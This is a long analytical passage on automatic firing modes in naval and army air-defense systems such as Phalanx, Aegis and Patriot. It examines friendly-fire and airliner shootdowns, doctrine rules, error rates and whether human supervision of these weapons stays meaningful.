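Brindel's worry also hardly applied to the Mirage. Its expected course would have taken it past Stark at 7.4 km, and Phalanx opens fire at about 3.7 km. Setting the gun to automatic would not have endangered the plane unless the pilot turned toward the ship, though other aircraft might have come closer.

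Manual mode partly avoids the trade-off against a single subsonic missile like the Exocet, because a prepared operator has time to approve the shot. But the operator has to be at the console, and the trade-off is unavoidable against faster missiles or several at once.

### Why navies changed procedures and kept the guns

After Stark, the obvious lesson was to switch the gun on sooner. Sharp's findings record that commanders modified the rules of engagement after the attack, but not how they changed them. Nine months later, a Silkworm missile came toward a convoy that included the destroyer USS Chandler. Its captain said he was within a minute or so of firing a missile at the Silkworm and had set Phalanx to fire automatically if it came close, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship*. In practice, mode discipline means that the crew raises the setting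 when a threat appears and lowers it afterwards. Chandler's conduct was the opposite of Stark's, though one ship can't show that the whole fleet had changed.

Less reform is documented after the wrongful firings. The Navy suspended operations for an unprecedented safety review in the weeks after the Iwo Jima accident, but the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Suspends Operations to Review Safety* attributes the suspension to at least ten significant accidents. The immediate trigger was an electrical fire on another ship. Japan's pause in live firing was more clearly a response to a single accident. The Department of Defense's account of the Missouri incident mentions no change in procedure.

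The natural remedy for that incident is a safe arc, a range of directions in which the gun may not fire. With one friendly ship some distance away, the arc blocks little of the gun's coverage. Missouri was about 270 meters long, so at 4 km it filled less than 4 degrees of Jarrett's horizon. With a margin of 5 degrees on each side, the arc would take up about 14 degrees, or 4 percent of the full circle. A tight formation quickly blocks much more, and the arc has to move as the ships do. A missile can also arrive through the arc. The Exocets that hit Stark came from near the edge of an area its gun couldn't cover, which may have helped them get through, and every safe arc adds a little to that kind of gap.

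Navies had strong reasons to keep the gun despite these failures. Few other weapons could stop a missile in the last few kilometers, and two missiles had just badly damaged the frigate Stark. At sea, the wrongful firings killed one person and destroyed one aircraft. These totals don't measure how often each error occurs, but they help explain why the argument for withdrawing the gun was weak.

Officials blamed the Stark incident on poor command, the Missouri incident on a malfunction and the Yūgiri incident, in the end, on human error. Better training, maintenance and exercise rules are sensible responses to these problems. But officials did not treat selecting targets by motion as the underlying problem, although it probably contributed to the risk in the Yūgiri incident and possibly in the Missouri incident.

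### Whether short range limits the harm

Phalanx's short range protects distant bystanders. Its bullets can fly about 5.5 km, so they cannot reach an airliner cruising at 10 km. USS Vincennes used longer-range missiles when it shot down an airliner in 1988. The Phalanx rounds that reached Missouri had lost most of their energy over the distance, so three of them only left dents.

But the gun's bullets can reach and endanger an area about 13 times as large as the one in which they are fully effective, a circle 1.5 km in radius. Missouri was outside that circle and near or inside the edge of the larger area.

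Friendly forces are also especially likely to be in that larger circle, because warships escort one another, aircraft return to their carriers, and exercises deliberately bring ships and target aircraft close together. Short range therefore limits how far the harm can spread but does little to protect those nearby, who were friendly forces in all three naval accidents.

An operator could also do little to stop a short burst. At 75 rounds a second, the gun has fired 150 rounds by the time a person who needs two seconds to react can stop it. As the crew had set it up, Jarrett's gun appears to have met all five conditions for automatic fire, since the ships were under missile attack and an operator could override it, but it still hit Missouri. The two exercises did not meet the conditions even before anything went wrong. Nobody was attacking, so there was no emergency that ruled out approval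 of each target, and the object that Yūgiri's gun destroyed had two people in it.

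## Aegis: automatic modes on a long-range system

Phalanx protects a few kilometers around a ship. Aegis can also fire without a person approving each target, but its missiles can reach aircraft far beyond the range of any close-in gun. Aegis is a combat system, the computers and displays that connect a warship's sensors to its weapons. Its main radar, the SPY-1, tracks many objects at once. A computer called Command and Decision sorts the tracks and shows them to the crew, who can fire Standard missiles at aircraft and missiles or use other weapons against ships and submarines. The US Navy introduced Aegis in 1983 and now has it on more than 80 ships, according to Scharre's *Army of None*.

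*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Aegis with Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy among weapons that can select and engage targets "under defined conditions". On an Aegis ship, the captain and crew define those conditions.

### Rules written before the fight

The crew writes the conditions as doctrine statements, which are if-then rules. Each sets limits on things the system measures, such as speed, height, range, bearing and IFF replies, and specifies an action for any track that falls inside all the limits.

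The action can be something short of firing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led, lists several statements from the cruiser USS Vincennes. One labeled an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, at 55,000 feet or higher, and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Another alerted the crew to inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. A third sent an IFF query once a minute to every track more than 5 miles away.

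Current firing rules are secret, so the rule below is invented. In this example, a ship has a hostile coast to its northeast, and its captain wants Aegis to fire automatically at sea-skimming missiles from that direction. The missile is also invented, but the airliner's figures come from Aegis data on Iran Air Flight 655, recorded about a minute before the USS Vincennes shot it down in July 1988.

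| Property | Limit in the rule | Cruise missile | Airliner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bearing from the ship | 000° to 090° | 040°: yes | 018°: yes |
| Range | 5 to 30 km | 25 km: yes | 29.6 km: yes |
| Height | Under 500 feet | 30 feet: yes | 11,230 feet: no |
| Speed | Over 450 knots | 580 knots: yes | 371 knots: no |
| Closest point of approach | Under 2 km | 0 km: yes | About 6.5 km: no |
| IFF | No reply | No reply: yes | Civil code: no |

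Aegis would fire at the missile and leave the airliner alone, since the airliner fails four tests and one failure is enough.

The airliner's closest point of approach follows from two recorded positions. It was 16 nautical miles away on a bearing of 018°, and then 10 nautical miles away on 010°. Measured east and north of the ship, it moved from (4.9, 15.2) to (1.7, 9.8), a change of (−3.2, −5.4). The formula used above for Phalanx gives

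miss distance = |4.9 × (−5.4) − 15.2 × (−3.2)| / 6.3 ≈ 3.5 nautical miles

or about 6.5 km.

The invented rule does not cover slow attack drones or missiles that dive from a great height, so the captain would need further rules for those. Under the rule, the system would also fire at a friendly jet coming back low and fast with a broken IFF set. Each rule the captain adds to close a gap in the defense may also cover more friendly or civilian aircraft.

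### From manual to Auto-Special

Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training center in Virginia, showed Scharre the system's four firing settings. In Manual, the crew carries out each step. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution. Auto SM automates more of the process, but a person still has to act before a missile leaves the ship. Only Auto-Special lets the system fire without a person approving each target. A captain can use different settings for different threats, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles.

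A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting the statements months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew switches the statements on with the weapons disabled and checks whether anything in the area would make the system fire. This test provides some of the information about local traffic that Phalanx lacks. The crew disables the weapons with a key called the Fire Inhibit Switch, and no voltage can reach a missile unless somebody turns the key to green.

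Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, though he can delegate this authority in writing to the tactical action officer. Galluch said he was comfortable spending months in the Persian Gulf with no doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready. A single button can then activate a package of doctrine statements to defend against a saturation attack.

The demonstration shows how much time that button could save. A manual shot took well under a minute, a Semi-Auto shot less than half as long, and an Auto-Special shot a few seconds. A 40-second manual shot, for example, would fit within the 90 seconds a ship has against a subsonic sea-skimmer but not the 30 seconds it has against a fast one. Galluch's own reason for wanting the button was workload. Ten or twelve people may be directing fighters, fighting small boats and launching a helicopter when several missiles arrive from different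 directions, and they could miss one.

Even in Auto-Special, the tactical action officer kept the key at red until Galluch ordered the shot, then turned it back immediately afterwards. The crew also destroyed a simulated missile in flight by pressing a button, which is impossible with bullets. But this was a rehearsed drill in front of a visitor, so it is better evidence of what the Navy teaches than of what tired crews do.

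### The Ship Self-Defense System

On ships without Aegis, the Ship Self-Defense System can similarly either recommend firing or fire automatically. As *Close-In Weapon System Radar* explains, the system combines radar detections, intercepted radar emissions and IFF replies into one track for each object and ranks the threats. In automatic mode, it can fire weapons, release decoys and jam an incoming missile's radar.

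The system saves the time people would spend comparing displays, talking to each other and choosing a weapon. It does not improve the sensors or weapons themselves.

An unnecessary decoy usually costs much less than an unnecessary missile, so it would make sense to release decoys on weaker evidence. But decoys can still do harm, as when Jarrett's gun fired at Missouri's chaff. The system mainly controls short-range weapons, so it meets the five conditions about as well as Phalanx does.

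### USS Vincennes: the recording and the crew's account

On the morning of July 3, 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz, after boats had fired at its helicopter. Iran Air 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Aegis detected it at once, 47 nautical miles away. Seven minutes later, Vincennes destroyed the airliner with two Standard missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

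The ship's computers recorded the radar data and most of the crew's button presses. Fogarty's team compared these recordings with what the crew remembered.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF | Only Mode III, which civil aircraft use | Also Mode II, a military mode, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height around launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
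| Speed around launch | 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Path | Inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide | Turning into an attack position |

The false IFF reading probably came from the way the receiver's range window worked. An operator had to move the window by hand to follow an aircraft. If he left it over Bandar Abbas, the receiver may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. After that reading, much of the crew treated the contact as an F-14.

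The wrong speed may have come from a reused track number. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474. When the ship's computer matched it with a track from the frigate USS Sides, it switched to Sides's number, 4131. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that Captain Will Rogers then asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the aircraft that had the number by then, an American jet far away. The recordings fit this account, since they show that an operator briefly called up 4474 when it was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots.

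A medical team that advised the inquiry instead explained the reports of descent as "scenario fulfillment," in which a person who is sure of what is happening may reject data that don't fit. The ship's large screens couldn't show altitude in real time, and the officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on what a more junior sailor was shouting without checking the readout on his own console.

People made every decision to fire. Rogers told his superior that he would shoot when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, and his superior agreed but told him to warn it first. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, but Fogarty found that their standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. At 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because nobody had detected a fighter's radar emissions. One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised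 a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers turned the firing key about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the contact.

The record of button presses confirms that nothing fired automatically. One operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles, while another officer, trying to authorize it, repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons. The only close-in gun working at the time was in automatic mode, but its "hold fire" setting was on.

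The first public account repeated the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially described a fast, diving aircraft outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's report corrected all three points but concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on what he was told. That conclusion is open to doubt because it came from within Rogers's own chain of command. The report's factual findings are more credible because they rest on recordings that contradict the crew.

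### Two lessons that pull apart

The title of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* summed up the early verdict. Scharre argues that more automation might have helped, because a computer does not get overwhelmed and a system running well-written doctrine should not have fired at a climbing airliner with a civil IFF code. Fogarty came close to agreeing when he wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

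The case does show that approval can fail under stress even when several people take part. Four people who each misread a display one time in ten will all be wrong one time in 10,000 if they check it independently, but one time in ten if three of them repeat what the first one said. Crowe noted that three other crew members supported the report of descent, but that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

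The captain of Sides, David Carlson, correctly judged the contact to be an airliner, although his radar was less capable than that of Vincennes. He did not speak up because he assumed that Vincennes had better information, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. His silence resembles automation bias, since he deferred to a system whose data supported his own judgment.

Doctrine also might not have spared the airliner. Standing orders required crews to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so a rule to engage inbound enemies would have included Flight 655 from takeoff. The general in charge of the region ordered a correction after the shootdown. The airliner also flew straight through the simple alert rule's band, between 15 and 30 miles, but the U.S. Department of Defense found that no target triggered an alert and gave no reason with that finding. Perhaps the rule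 had a further condition or wasn't active.

The opposite lesson is that automatic fire at long range would endanger airliners. Rogers planned to shoot at a distance of about 37 km, and a circle with that radius covers 45 times the area Phalanx bullets can reach. Crowe estimated that air corridors covered more than half of the Persian Gulf, so a circle of that size would often contain civil traffic.

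The threshold for firing also depends on how many people each kind of error would kill. In Stark's case, F / (F + M) was about 5 percent, with two people in a friendly aircraft and 37 deaths from an attack. If the aircraft might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold rises to 290/327, or 89 percent. It falls to 74 percent if an attack would kill 100 sailors, but even that is far more certainty than motion alone can usually provide.

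Rogers's crew had some reason to suspect a military aircraft. During the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Iranian fighters had also taken off during the last major clash, in April. But most military flights were not attacks, so even if the contact had been a fighter, the probability that it was attacking would have been well below 89 percent.

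I think the two lessons are compatible once we specify which targets an automatic rule covers. Under a rule restricted to very low and very fast objects, the system probably wouldn't have fired on Flight 655, even given the crew's mistaken figures, because sea-skimming missiles don't fly at 7,800 feet. But a rule broad enough to stop an attacking F-14 might have led the system to kill the same 290 people without any human error.

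### The Red Sea and USS Gettysburg

The Red Sea campaign of 2023 to 2025 tested Aegis much harder than the Gulf had. More than 30 American surface warships took part in sustained combat, mostly defending against Houthi drones and missiles, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy has not published how often their crews used Auto-Special, but it has released an investigation of the campaign's best-known error, in which Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18.

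Shortly before 2 a.m. on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired Standard missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first crew survived by ejecting just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

The carrier group had struck Yemen for the first time hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles. Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for more of those missiles, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports.

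Much of the equipment that could have corrected them was working badly. Gettysburg's IFF failed intermittently, and so did Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship had restricted its own radar until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had faults too. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch had just changed and that the new operators did not know the IFF was down.

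The crew was also out of practice with the rest of the group. Gettysburg directed air defense for the group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, and had no part in planning the night's strikes. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, but investigators found that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard.

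They still held the captain responsible. His decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Task & Purpose, and people at several levels could have prevented it. The published accounts don't give the Aegis setting, but the findings treat the shot as the captain's decision, which suggests that the setting required approval.

Gettysburg weakens the case for automation that Vincennes seemed to support. The Vincennes system had the right data while the crew's account was wrong, but on Gettysburg a rule that relied on IFF would have used the same faulty data as the crew. Gettysburg's captain at least had other information that pointed to friendly jets, though he failed to use it.

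The shootdown also weakens Scharre's account of Aegis as a model of safe operation. He wrote that nothing like Vincennes had happened in nearly thirty years, which he credited to constant practice and tight control. Both had declined on Gettysburg, and the crew had not properly reported the faults to their superiors. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Navy officers acknowledged that the IFF problem affected ships well beyond the cruisers.

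### Why crews save Auto-Special for the worst raids

People approved the shots in both shootdowns, so neither is direct evidence about Auto-Special. They do show how easily a crew can mistake a piloted aircraft for a threat, and how little information a rule could rely on to make the same distinction. A sea-skimming missile is easier to identify because almost nothing else flies so low and so fast toward a warship.

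The risk also depends on how long the system stays in automatic mode. Suppose that a friendly or civilian aircraft wrongly matches a firing rule once every 10,000 hours. Over a six-month deployment of about 4,400 hours, the chance of at least one such match is 36 percent if the rule is always active. If the captain activates it only during ten hours of attacks, the chance is 0.1 percent. The ship loses little protection this way, provided that somebody recognizes the attack in time to activate the rule, which Stark's crew failed to do.

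Against a saturation attack by cruise missiles, Auto-Special meets four of the five conditions. The targets are objects, the purpose is defense, the crew has no time to approve each shot, and an operator can turn the key or destroy a missile in flight. It meets the other condition only in part, because the duration is short if the captain follows the Navy's practice, but the area is much wider than a close-in gun's. Against aircraft, Auto-Special would also fail the condition that targets be objects, and often the one about time, since even Rogers had more than three minutes.

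## Patriot in 2003: automatic operation among friendly aircraft

Patriot is a long-range system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. A battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control station with a small crew, and a battalion headquarters directs several batteries. Like Aegis, Patriot can fire with or without human approval of each target. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto his jet. A crew approved one of the two Patriot shootdowns, and the other resulted from an order that the officer had not meant as an order to fire.

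### How the computer classifies a track

The Patriot computer sorts tracks into categories such as aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. According to Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the computer relies on a track's flight profile, its point of origin and whether it follows the rules for friendly air traffic. A missing IFF reply also counts against a track. The crew then sees a symbol for the category on a screen, so if the computer misclassifies a track, the crew starts with wrong information about it.

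Each category covers a range of flight profiles. A wider range misses fewer missiles but includes more friendly aircraft, the same trade-off as in Phalanx's allowance for maneuver.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) gives the best account of the two firing modes. Hawley worked with the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist. Patriot waits for an operator's approval before firing in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-none, because the crew has few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

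Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Fewer objects at that altitude are easily mistaken for a warhead, and commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army fielded it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

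That changed after engineers upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to take part in each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army was confident in it afterward, but the record behind that confidence was disputed. According to Bode and Watts, official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, while an inquiry for a House committee put the figure below 9 percent.

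In Patriot's worst failure of that war, a battery did not intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software had made the battery's tracking less and less precise. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, adds that specialists already had a correction but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

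### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It queried the track by IFF, got no reply and launched in self-defense, as its rules of engagement allowed.

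The Patriot computer's criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq much more closely. The Tornado met them as it started its descent. If the Patriot crew had waited, the aircraft's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify the track, but the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

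IFF should have prevented the shot. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, was working, but the Tornado didn't reply, most likely because its IFF had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although if the Tornado's IFF had no power, it might not have replied in Mode 1 either.

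The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF set had failed. The planners who wrote the Tornado's return route hadn't taken the Patriot positions into account.

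A person launched the missile, so this wasn't automatic fire. It is closer to automation bias, an operator's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The crew did check for an IFF reply, but the lack of one had already helped the computer classify the track as a missile, so the check mostly repeated the same evidence.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the pilot took a sign of danger as proof of an enemy. Nobody was hurt. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes the target as a radar, while *Machine Failing* says the pilot destroyed the battery. Coalition pilots had come to fear flying near Patriots because the radars locked onto them so often.

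After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a second check before any engagement. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", but this safeguard failed on April 2.

According to Hawley, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars could generate such "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up a US Navy F/A-18 nearby. The pilot died; Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*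 names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

Under the commanders' remedy, an order that sounded like preparation was also the decision to fire. Hawley writes that the tactical director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he could still have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, and he doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18.

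Against ballistic missiles, Patriot met three conditions: the target was an object, the purpose was defense, and there was no time for approval. An operator could also stop it, at least in principle. But it covered a wide area and stayed on watch for weeks, so it failed the condition on area and duration. Against supposed anti-radiation missiles, a crew with a minute to decide had some time for approval. The rules for both kinds of missile named only missiles as targets. People died because the computer misclassified a piloted aircraft in one case and tracked a nonexistent missile in the other. Limiting a system to materiel targets therefore protects people only to the extent that it classifies targets correctly.

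### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the invasion. Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and called the missile defense a "substantial success".

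In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board rounded the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles to 4,000 to 1. It also counted up to 40 American batteries and 22 allied ones, or about 60 in total, so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

As with Phalanx near a busy air base, a classifier can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Let m be the number of missiles, d the share of them that the computer recognizes, n the number of friendly flights, and f the share of those flights that it mistakes for a missile. Then

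share of alarms that are real = (m × d) / (m × d + n × f)

The table uses the real numbers of missiles and flights and assumes that the computer recognizes every missile. The error rates in the first three rows are invented. The last row is based on the two friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down.

| Friendly flights mistaken for a missile | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
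| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

A computer that correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly flights would still be wrong in four out of five alarms. For at least half of its alarms to be right, it could mistake no more than about one friendly flight in 4,600 for a missile. The error rate per observation would have to be even lower, because several batteries may see the same aircraft. With a million observations, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms, more than the number of real missiles.

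The alarm that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew was less credible than these figures suggest, because it warned of an anti-radiation missile and all nine real missiles were ballistic. Neither inquiry's published summary mentions Iraq firing an anti-radiation missile. If Iraq fired none, every anti-radiation missile alarm was false.

In a heavy missile attack, far more of the alarms would be real. The Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol suited such attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

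Counts of Patriot's engagements differ because authors include different events. Hawley uses a total of 11, the nine missiles plus the two lost aircraft, which makes 18 percent of the engagements friendly fire. *Machine Failing* also includes the F-16, which gives three out of 12, or 25 percent. The lower figure better measures Patriot's own firing errors, since no Patriot fired at the F-16.

### What Hawley found about supervision

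In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked how crews could be alert when needed if their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory gave the question to Hawley. The incidents hadn't surprised him, because he had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army would have trouble with the automatic mode.

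One of his findings is that people are poor at watching a system that almost never requires them to act. In Iraq, the whole force of 60 batteries faced nine missiles in 30 days, or about one every three days. A crew could easily have gone through the war without a real target.

Crews also lose skill when a machine does the work, as they get less practice at doing it by hand. They become slower to notice that something is wrong and to take over. The Army made this worse after 1991 by reducing crews' training and experience. Bode and Watts, citing Scharre, report that the officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

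Hawley puts most weight on crews' trust in a system they did not understand. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and crews learned to believe the system without learning when it was likely to be wrong. *Machine Failing* reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor told trainees about it. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

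The published details support this last finding better than the one about vigilance. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track, queried it and fired within about a minute, so they were evidently attentive but had no reason to doubt the symbol. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director seems to have misunderstood what his order would do. Hawley's early warning adds to his credibility, but he was also defending his own prediction. He concedes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors much better than their timing or number.

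He would keep the automatic mode. He argues that in a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, a crew that insisted on approving or closely checking each shot could be overwhelmed, so trusting the machine too little would be as dangerous as trusting it too much.

### Whether supervision had become nominal

Bode and Watts go further, arguing that human control over air defense systems has often become "meaningless". They catalogued 28 such systems and examined accidents with four of them: the Aegis shootdown by Vincennes, the Patriot incidents, the Buk missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Tor missile that destroyed Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. They argue that operators don't understand the machines, have too little time to deliberate, and have been left with less to decide after each upgrade. In their view, states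 have quietly set a low standard for what counts as control by accepting this in practice.

In their view, an operator has real control only if they understand how the system selects targets and where it fails, understand the wider situation, and can question the machine's output. Although a person formally made the decision to fire, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado arguably met none of these conditions. It didn't know how broad the system's criteria for identifying missiles were, had little contact with headquarters, and had learned to trust the symbol on its display.

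The two airliner cases add less to the argument about automation. Neither system's mode is known, and Bode and Watts think the Tor was probably in manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer shouldn't have confused them. The Tor's crew had heard repeated warnings of cruise missiles, couldn't reach its superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. The Buk's launch vehicle was apparently operating without the command vehicle and radar that normally accompany it. Both crews were isolated and poorly informed, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and that could lead to a mistaken shot at any level of automation.

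Studying accidents also leaves out the occasions when supervision worked, since nobody investigates an aircraft that a crew decided not to shoot down. There were probably many such occasions in Iraq. Bode and Watts quote a reporter who traveled with Patriot units and described operators seeing false missiles, some of which were friendly aircraft and some nothing at all. If the computer misidentified one flight in 1,000, it produced 41 false alarms, 39 of which did not lead to shootdowns. Some of those tracks may have corrected themselves, but crews presumably rejected others. Supervision in 2003 was therefore unreliable, but probably more than nominal.

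### Remedies and their costs

Better IFF is the most obvious remedy. Suppose that one friendly flight in 200 looks like an anti-radiation missile at some point, and that IFF fails on one flight in ten. If the two are independent, one flight in 2,000 draws a false alarm, or about 20 in 41,000. If IFF fails on only one flight in 100, the false alarms fall to about two. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The RAF's commander recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after takeoff and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of failure.

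IFF would probably not have saved the F/A-18, because a ghost track has no transponder to answer a query. The case also complicates the idea of using automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to respond, because the batteries were already operating that way.

The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's major actions. *Machine Failing* doubts that more control would have helped much, since operators with bad IFF data had little time or information with which to overrule the computer. It traces the problem to how the Army bought the software, because crews tried it only after the design was almost finished, and argues for involving them much earlier. The Tornado case partly supports both views. More control would not have given the crew the information it lacked, but the crew could have avoided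 the shot by waiting for the track to change, although a habit of waiting would have been dangerous against a real missile.

The strictest new rule came after the F/A-18 loss, when the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission. The rule did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

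The Army also changed its training. Crews now practice incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the system about its classifications, and the Army accepts that the system can be wrong. But Hawley found that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

He also reports that similar errors still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script. He gives no numbers, so it is unclear whether the errors had become rarer. As with live firings of Phalanx, a rare error that would matter over 41,000 flights could easily fail to appear in a small number of trials.

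## Iron Dome and C-RAM: defending populated areas from rockets and shells

Iron Dome is an Israeli system that shoots down short-range rockets and shells before they land on towns. C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), the US Army's land-based version of the Phalanx gun, does a similar job for military bases. Over populated areas, these weapons can also harm people on the ground, because missed rounds and pieces of the target fall.

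Both systems have only seconds to act. C-RAM crews in Iraq and Afghanistan still approved their shots, which suggests that a shortage of time is not enough to make militaries automate the decision to fire. Accounts of what Iron Dome's crews do contradict each other.

### How Iron Dome chooses which rockets to stop

Hezbollah fired almost 4,000 rockets into northern Israel in the summer of 2006. Moment's *Inside the Iron Dome* (2018), which draws on the memories of project manager Chanoch Levin, describes how Israel then looked for a defense. One American company offered a laser and another offered Phalanx, but the defense minister preferred a plan by Rafael, a state-owned Israeli arms maker, for small interceptor missiles. He insisted that each interception cost less than $100,000. Israel deployed the first battery near Beersheba on March 27, 2011, and a battery on the outskirts of Ashkelon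 made the first interception on April 7.

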